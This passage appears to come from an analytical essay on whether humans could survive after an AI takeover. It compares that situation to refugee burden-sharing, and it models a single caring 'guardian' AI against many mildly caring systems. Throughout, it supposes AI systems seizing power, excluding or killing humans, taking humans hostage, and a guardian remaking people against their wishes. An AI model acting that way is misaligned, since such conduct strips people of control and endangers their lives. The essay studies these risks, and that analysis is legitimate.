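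The law encourages this behaviour. Betts points out that states have a strong legal duty not to send refugees back into danger, but only weak duties towards refugees elsewhere. A state can therefore avoid most of its obligations by keeping refugees from reaching its territory. AI systems with a rule against harming the humans in their care could have the same incentive. For example, a system that had to feed anyone living on its land, but owed nothing to people outside it, would have a reason to keep humans out.

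Under European Union rules, the country where an asylum seeker first arrives has usually been responsible for the claim, which leaves much of the work to countries on the Mediterranean. To share the work more evenly, EU governments agreed in September 2015 to relocate 160,000 people from Italy and Greece within two years, over the objections of Hungary, Slovakia, Romania and the Czech Republic. EU governments moved about 35,000, or 22% of the target. Hungary and Poland took nobody, and the Czech Republic took 12 people. In 2020, after the scheme had ended, the EU's highest court ruled that these three countries had broken the law.

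Refusals explain only part of the shortfall. About 54,000 of the places were meant for people in Hungary, which declined to take part as a beneficiary. The scheme also accepted only people from countries whose citizens had a high success rate in asylum claims, and many refugees did not want to go where officials would have sent them. *Why refugee burden-sharing initiatives fail* argues that free riding and burden shifting still help explain the EU's difficulties. Germany's response is harder to explain this way, because it registered around 890,000 asylum seekers in 2015, far more than the whole relocation scheme was meant to move.

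The EU's new Pact on Migration and Asylum, which has applied since June 2026, makes contributions compulsory but more flexible. Each year, members pledge to relocate people, pay money or send staff and equipment as part of a "solidarity pool". For 2027 the reference level was 30,000 relocations or €600 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU to finalise migration solidarity pool as six nations seek exemptions* (2026). A country can therefore pay €20,000 instead of taking one person.

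Compulsion has achieved little so far. Euronews' *EU migration pact delivers just 1,283 asylum relocations in first year* (2026) reported that EU countries were set to relocate only 1,283 people in 2026, although the pact has an annual minimum of 30,000. The rules applied for only part of that year, and some countries may have provided money or staff instead of relocating people. But in December 2026 ministers reduced the pool for 2027 to about 11,000 relocations, according to Euronews' *EU cuts asylum relocation pledges, leaving frontline countries with less support* (2026).

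Exemptions explain part of the reduction. The Brussels Times reports that six countries asked to contribute less because of migration they had already handled, and all six succeeded. Austria, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Estonia and Poland will contribute nothing, and Bulgaria will take ten people. Some of these claims are reasonable. Poland, for example, has taken in a very large number of Ukrainians. But when past burdens count as a reason to contribute less, every country has an incentive to argue that its own were unusually heavy. AI systems negotiating over humans could make similar claims about land they had already given up or heat they had already avoided producing.

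### Who pays now

Worldwide, the number of refugees a country hosts depends more on its location than on its wealth. UNHCR's *Global Trends* (2026) counts 35.6 million refugees and others needing international protection under its mandate at the end of 2025. Of these, 65% were in countries next to their own and 68% in low- and middle-income countries. The largest hosts were Colombia (2.8 million), Germany (2.7 million), Türkiye (2.4 million), Uganda (1.9 million), Iran (1.7 million) and Chad (1.5 million). All except Germany are close to a major source of refugees. Chad, one of the poorest countries in the world, hosts roughly one refugee for every 14 inhabitants.

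Geography at least makes it clear which state has to act first, a question that identical parties in the volunteer's dilemma struggle to settle. But if an AI system had to act first because most humans lived on its territory, it might not be the one that cared most or had the most to spare.

Resettlement, which moves refugees from their first host country to another that has agreed to take them, depends much more on choice. UNHCR estimated that 2.9 million refugees needed it in 2025. Only 81,800 arrived through resettlement or private sponsorship that year, less than half the 188,800 who arrived in 2024. Most of the fall was in the United States, which took about 100,000 in 2024 and 11,500 in 2025. Other countries together also took fewer people than in 2024.

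Funding for UNHCR followed a similar course. The United States provided roughly two fifths of the agency's money in 2024. It and other donors then cut their aid, and available funding fell from $5.2 billion in 2024 to $3.9 billion in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Severe funding cuts could leave nearly 8.3 mln without vital assistance* (2026). Ammon News' *UN refugee agency's funding shortfall is impacting refugees worldwide, chief says* (2026) reports that by October 2026 UNHCR had secured $3 billion of the $8.5 billion it needed for the year. The agency had cut its staff from 20,000 to under 12,000 since 2024. It is asking for only $7.1 billion for 2027, according to AFP's *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 bn in 2027* (2026).

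When the largest donor gave less, some of the others cut their aid too. Pure altruists with unchanged budgets and concern would have given more. These donors, too, may have become less concerned about refugees or had more urgent uses for the money. Or they may give only as long as others do, like many people in public goods experiments. Either way, we cannot rely on C to replace B just because B has stopped contributing.

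Cuts can also do disproportionate damage. "Protection has a floor," UNHCR's head, Barham Salih, told its executive committee, meaning that below a certain level the system begins to fail instead of just shrinking. In Ethiopia, for example, the agency had suspended the registration of refugees. Refugee protection thus behaves like a threshold good, and a sealed habitat for humans would have a much sharper threshold.

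### How far the comparison goes

UNHCR needed $8.5 billion in 2026, about 75 millionths of world output. That share is small but still about 75,000 times a billionth, and host countries also pay for much of refugees' housing, schooling and health care. AI systems that controlled many stars would have to give up a far smaller share of their resources to keep humans alive. Suhrke and Hans's exception for small numbers suggests that humanitarian concern might be enough in that case.

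The EU's record, however, makes the exception look narrow. Its reference level of 30,000 relocations is about one person for every 15,000 residents, and €600 million is about 30 millionths of the EU's annual output. Governments still cut the pool by nearly two thirds. Money is a poor measure of what they were trying to avoid, because many of their voters object to admitting refugees however little it costs. An AI system would have no voters to answer to, so it would not have to give up power to be generous. But it might have its own objection to humans, such as wanting the particular land they live on, which would remain however few resources they needed.

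Refugees also have advantages that humans would lack after an AI takeover. They can work, and they can often choose where to seek safety, as millions of Ukrainians did after 2022. They also have relatives and sympathisers who vote. In September 2015, photographs of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian toddler who drowned on the way to Greece, led many Europeans to demand that their governments do more. Humans could pressure an AI system only if another system was willing to do so for them.

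## Is one AI system that cares strongly better than many that care slightly?

An AI system would take risks or give up a lot for humans only if it cared about them a good deal. A guardian AI is a single system that cares strongly and lastingly about humans and acts to protect them. We can compare two hypothetical worlds. In the first, a guardian owns 1% of all resources and puts human survival ahead of its other aims, while the other systems are indifferent to humans. In the second, there is no guardian, but a thousand equal systems would each give up a billionth of their resources to keep humans alive.

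### Paying and defending

As before, keeping humans alive takes one ten-billionth of all resources. An attacker would gain a tenth of all resources by getting rid of humans during the scramble for Earth, and a billionth after the systems have spread through space. The chances of survival come from the contest model, in which a protector deters an attack by spending as much as the attacker would gain.

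| | Guardian with 1% of all resources | A thousand mild systems deciding separately | The same thousand acting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep | paid in full | 1% of what humans need | paid in full |
| Chance of surviving an attack during the scramble for Earth | 32% | almost none | almost none |
| Chance of surviving an attack after expansion into space | 100% | 0.05% | 50% |

The guardian does at least as well in every row, but 32% is a poor chance. The guardian would need to own about a tenth of all resources, and commit nearly all of that share, to make humans safe during the scramble.

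Slight concern also does little to stop any of the thousand systems from attacking humans, because an attacker keeps everything it takes. A system that gained a billionth of all resources by killing humans would add a millionth to what it owned, which is a thousand times as much as it is willing to give up to keep humans alive.

The thousand mild systems do better at keeping Earth livable because they could agree to slow their industry for a month, whereas a guardian can't keep the planet cool alone. It could try to pay the others to wait, and covering their losses would take only about one part in 600 million of what it owns. But any of them could demand far more, and a guardian that puts humans first would find it hard to refuse. For the same reason, a rival that took humans hostage could demand almost everything the guardian had.

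### The odds of getting a guardian

Strong concern is presumably rarer than slight concern. Greenblatt, for example, put the chance of strong concern at 30% and of slight concern at 85%. Having many systems could make up for this rarity, because one that cares strongly may be enough to protect humans.

Suppose there are 20 systems, and each independently has a 5% chance of caring enough to be a guardian and a 5% chance of being hostile. The chance that at least one is a guardian is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the chance that at least one is hostile is the same. As with refuges and restraint, adding systems helps when one guardian is enough to save humans, and hurts when one hostile system is enough to kill them.

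Shared training and flaws would change both figures. In the middle row of the table, there is a 50% chance that all 20 systems turn out alike and a 50% chance that they are independent.

| How the systems are related | At least one cares enough | None is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 36% |
| 50% chance of being all alike | 35% | 65% |
| All alike | 5% | 95% |

Whether having more systems makes humans safer depends on whether a guardian could hold off every hostile system. Suppose each system is independently a guardian with probability 5%, hostile with probability 5%, and otherwise neither. If a guardian could hold off every hostile system, humans would survive whenever at least one guardian existed, which is more than 99% likely with 100 systems. If it couldn't, humans would need at least one guardian and no hostile systems. With n systems, the chance of that is 0.95ⁿ − 0.90ⁿ,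 which is 5% with one system, peaks at 26% with 13, and falls to 0.6% with 100.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world of many AI systems. They imagine that each new system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humans have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population survives, about a tenth of it will share humanity's values, and humans might also gain some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that long wars between the systems could kill humans as bystanders. Their estimate of a tenth also relies on the law of large numbers, which doesn't apply if all the systems share the same flaw.

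There may never be many powerful AI systems at once. In the basic model, the first powerful system disables the next one if it can prepare an attack before that rival has caught up and built its defences. A rival that is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to build defences is ready after 18 days, so it survives if the attack takes 30 days to prepare. If the attack takes 6 days, the first system disables the rival, and humans depend entirely on the first system.

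Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept the case for having many AI systems in *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, a page in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If people knew how to make one AI system in ten good, humanity might get a tenth of the universe by making a great many and hoping that the good ones struck a deal on its behalf. But they think even one in ten is far out of reach. Developers train AI systems rather than designing their aims, and caring about people in just the right way is a very narrow target. A thousand systems with slightly different strange aims would not help. It also would not be enough for a system to say early on that it cares. Flourishing people would have to be what best satisfies its aims, or those of its descendants, once it can do as it likes.

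Having many AI systems can help even if each one is unlikely to be good. If each had an independent chance of one in 10,000 of being good, a thousand systems would have about a 10% chance of including a good one. The argument that more systems won't help is much stronger if the failures have a common cause, such as nobody knowing how to give an AI system a particular aim, because another system made in the same way is then likely to fail too. Yudkowsky and Soares also want people to be happy, healthy and free, which is probably harder to achieve than survival alone.

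### Would concern survive competition?

Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong writer, makes several hopeful assumptions in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*: early AI systems are fairly nice, defensive technology works, and an agreement sets Earth aside as a protected zone. Arnold still guesses that most biological humans would die within 10 to 80 years, and considers 80 years very unrealistic.

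Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and a single "grabby" lineage that takes resources as fast as it can will come to own more and more. Once the rest of the solar system is in use, Earth's protection has to withstand whichever systems have grown the most. AI systems would also think so fast that they could go through hundreds or thousands of years of their own history in one calendar year. Arnold accepts that the systems might agree to stop this growth, but thinks they would have to agree while those that still cared about humans were dominant.

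Arnold draws on the economist Robin Hanson, whose *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) modelled colonists who settle a star, build up industry there and launch probes to further stars. Each star belongs to whoever arrives first. If the colonists vary in their aims and nobody can control them all, then after enough generations the leading edge contains only those who expand at the fastest sustainable speed. In a later essay, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson concluded that colonists at the edge would spend very little on luxuries, and looking after humans would be a luxury.

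But humans would be on Earth, where the expansion starts, and not at the frontier. In the same essay, Hanson argues that competition selects only weakly against leaving some colonists behind, and that a settled star is much easier to defend than to conquer. Life far behind the frontier would therefore depend largely on what the colonists who stayed there wanted. A guardian that held the solar system might keep it for a very long time, unless a rival had a long-range weapon and only wanted to destroy the system. Humans would be in more danger earlier, while the race was still going on around them.

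Selection of this kind also takes many generations. *Space races* notes that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, which gives evolution many chances to act. Probes sent straight to distant galaxies would go through only a few generations.

Christiano's point that selection against giving up a tiny share of resources is trivial also applies to this expansion. Growing from the sunlight that reaches Earth to the output of 10²¹ stars takes about 100 doublings. If a caring system diverts a share c of its growth to humans and an indifferent rival diverts nothing, the caring system will be 2^(−100c) times the rival's size when the rival has doubled 100 times.

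| Share of growth diverted to humans | Size compared with the rival |
|---|---|
| A billionth | 99.99999% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.1% |

A sensible guardian would therefore use only the resources needed to keep humans alive and leave any further help for later. Christiano explored a similar idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that, for any strategy an AI system with bad aims could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an equivalent strategy to gain about as much influence. A patient guardian could likewise build the same factories and probes as its rivals, then use the resources it gained to help humans once the competition was over.

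This works well for a guardian that wants a flourishing galaxy in a billion years, but less well for keeping present-day people alive, because they need air and protection throughout. In a comment on Christiano's post, the AI risk writer Wei Dai noted that influence gained later may not achieve what people want if the need is urgent. The guardian can wait to make people's lives splendid, but it has to defend them during the scramble, and that defence takes far more of its resources than anything else.

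Some rivals may also have an advantage that a guardian can't copy. In a talk on whether good values can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed "locust-like" value systems, which pursue growth and power for their own sake. A system that wants to use resources for something else loses if the race destroys them, so it has a reason to make a deal. But a locust-like system would burn a whole star to reach the next one slightly sooner. Nobody knows enough about the physics of space travel to say how much faster this would make it.

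The philosopher Nick Bostrom anticipated much of this debate in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He asked what would happen to conscious beings who enjoy life if they had to compete with more efficient minds that don't. He noted that the conscious beings' survival might be a public good, in which case they could disappear because of free riding.

Bostrom also distinguished two ways of being outcompeted. The beings could lose everything and die out, or they could keep what they had while their share of a growing world shrank. He called both disasters, because even in the milder one most of the universe would go to waste. People who mainly want to stay alive could accept a shrinking share if nobody took what they had left, but Bostrom doubted that they could stop others from taking it in the long run.

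Bostrom's solution was a singleton, a world order with only one decision-making power at the highest level. A local power that favoured less productive beings would fall behind powers that didn't, and it might drop the policy early if it foresaw this. On this view, a guardian with 1% of all resources wouldn't last. But Bostrom was thinking of policies that use a lot of resources, such as taxing efficient minds to support a large population of less efficient ones. Upkeep for humans would take only a hundred-millionth of what the guardian owned, so the serious handicap is again defence. A singleton also doesn't have to be a single mind. Bostrom's examples include a stable alliance, so a thousand systems that each care slightly could form one if they managed to agree.

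Competition between AI systems might encourage kindness. Beren Millidge (2025) argued against the fear that competing AI systems will all turn into identical resource-maximisers. Millidge pointed out that plankton compete fiercely for the same sunlight yet remain very diverse, partly because when one species becomes common, others benefit from specialising against it. Human affection and fairness also evolved under fierce competition, because groups that cooperate can defeat individuals that don't. If most AI systems were reasonably friendly, they would have strong reasons to band together against a hostile one.

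Millidge lists conditions for this kind of cooperation, including roughly equal power and repeated dealings in which each side remembers how the other behaved. Humans would have no power and little to offer after an AI takeover, as commenters on the talk pointed out. One noted that companies can build reputations and keep agreements even though we wouldn't value them for their own sake. Competition could therefore keep AI systems considerate towards one another while doing nothing for humans.

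Concern for humans can disappear by accident even when it takes too few resources for competition to remove it. Bostrom expected advanced minds to copy themselves almost perfectly, but thought they could still change in unforeseen ways as they learned, grew and combined with others. Suppose each lineage has a 1% chance per generation of losing its concern for humans. After 100 generations, a single system that cares strongly has a 37% chance of still caring. If the thousand systems that care slightly changed independently, about 370 would still care. Together, those 370 would give 3.7 times the resources needed to keep humans alive, so humanity could survive if they pooled their contributions.

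### What a guardian could do to humans

A guardian could care strongly about people and still be wrong about what is good for them. Soares's worry about kindness that goes wrong applies to strong concern as much as to slight concern, and a devoted guardian might work much harder to improve people who didn't want to be improved. A system that cared slightly could also remake humanity, since altering 8 billion people would take very few resources. But it would have less reason to fight anyone who objected, while a guardian would defend its mistaken plan as firmly as it defended humans.

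A commenter under Arnold's post compared humans to a family dog. The family may love the dog, but nobody asks whether it wants to be neutered, and it has no say if the family moves to the city and every good flat there forbids pets. The commenter also asked how humans could guarantee any bargain after permanently giving away all their power. They couldn't, so they would depend on the guardian AI wanting to keep its word. If the AI valued their freedom, it could let them run their own affairs and intervene only against outside threats.

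In the first world, the other AI systems are indifferent to humans, so they would have no reason to restrain the guardian. In the world of mild concern, humans might also end up in the care of a single system, since the one with the most concern multiplied by power tends to provide everything. But the other systems would still care a little about how it treated people. If they acted together, they would give up as much as a billionth of all resources to stop it from killing humans. They might not intervene against lesser abuses, or agree on what counted as abuse.

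The more power a guardian has, the better it can protect humans and the harder it is for anyone to stop it if it goes wrong. Arnold's preferred safeguard would need enough power to suppress every dangerous lineage permanently. According to Arnold, Hanson objects that this is an absurd amount of power and that many such safeguards would cause stagnation. Arnold agrees that the power would be extreme but sees no other way to prevent a bad future. Arnold adds that the safeguard would need the judgement to let interesting and unfamiliar things happen. One commenter replied that someone who saw the first steam engines in 1712 could not have planned a route to a permanently good future, and would probably have done harm by trying. A guardian that only defended a refuge would need much less power than Arnold's safeguard, and its mistakes would affect only the people inside.

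Even a guardian with perfect values is a single point of failure. Suppose it has a 10% chance of being destroyed or breaking down, and all humans die if that happens. If three such guardians each kept a third of humanity in a separate refuge, and their failures were independent, the chance of extinction would fall to 0.1%. Each person would still face a 10% risk of death, unless a surviving guardian could rescue people from a failing refuge.

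Several guardians would be dangerous if they shared one refuge and any of them could destroy it. If each of three guardians had a 10% chance of turning on humans, the chance that at least one did so would be 27%. Separate refuges avoid this problem as long as no guardian can reach the others' humans. People might also be able to move to another refuge if they disliked their own guardian and it let them leave. But if the guardians were copies of one model, a flaw in its values could ruin all three refuges, and the risk of extinction would rise back towards 10%.
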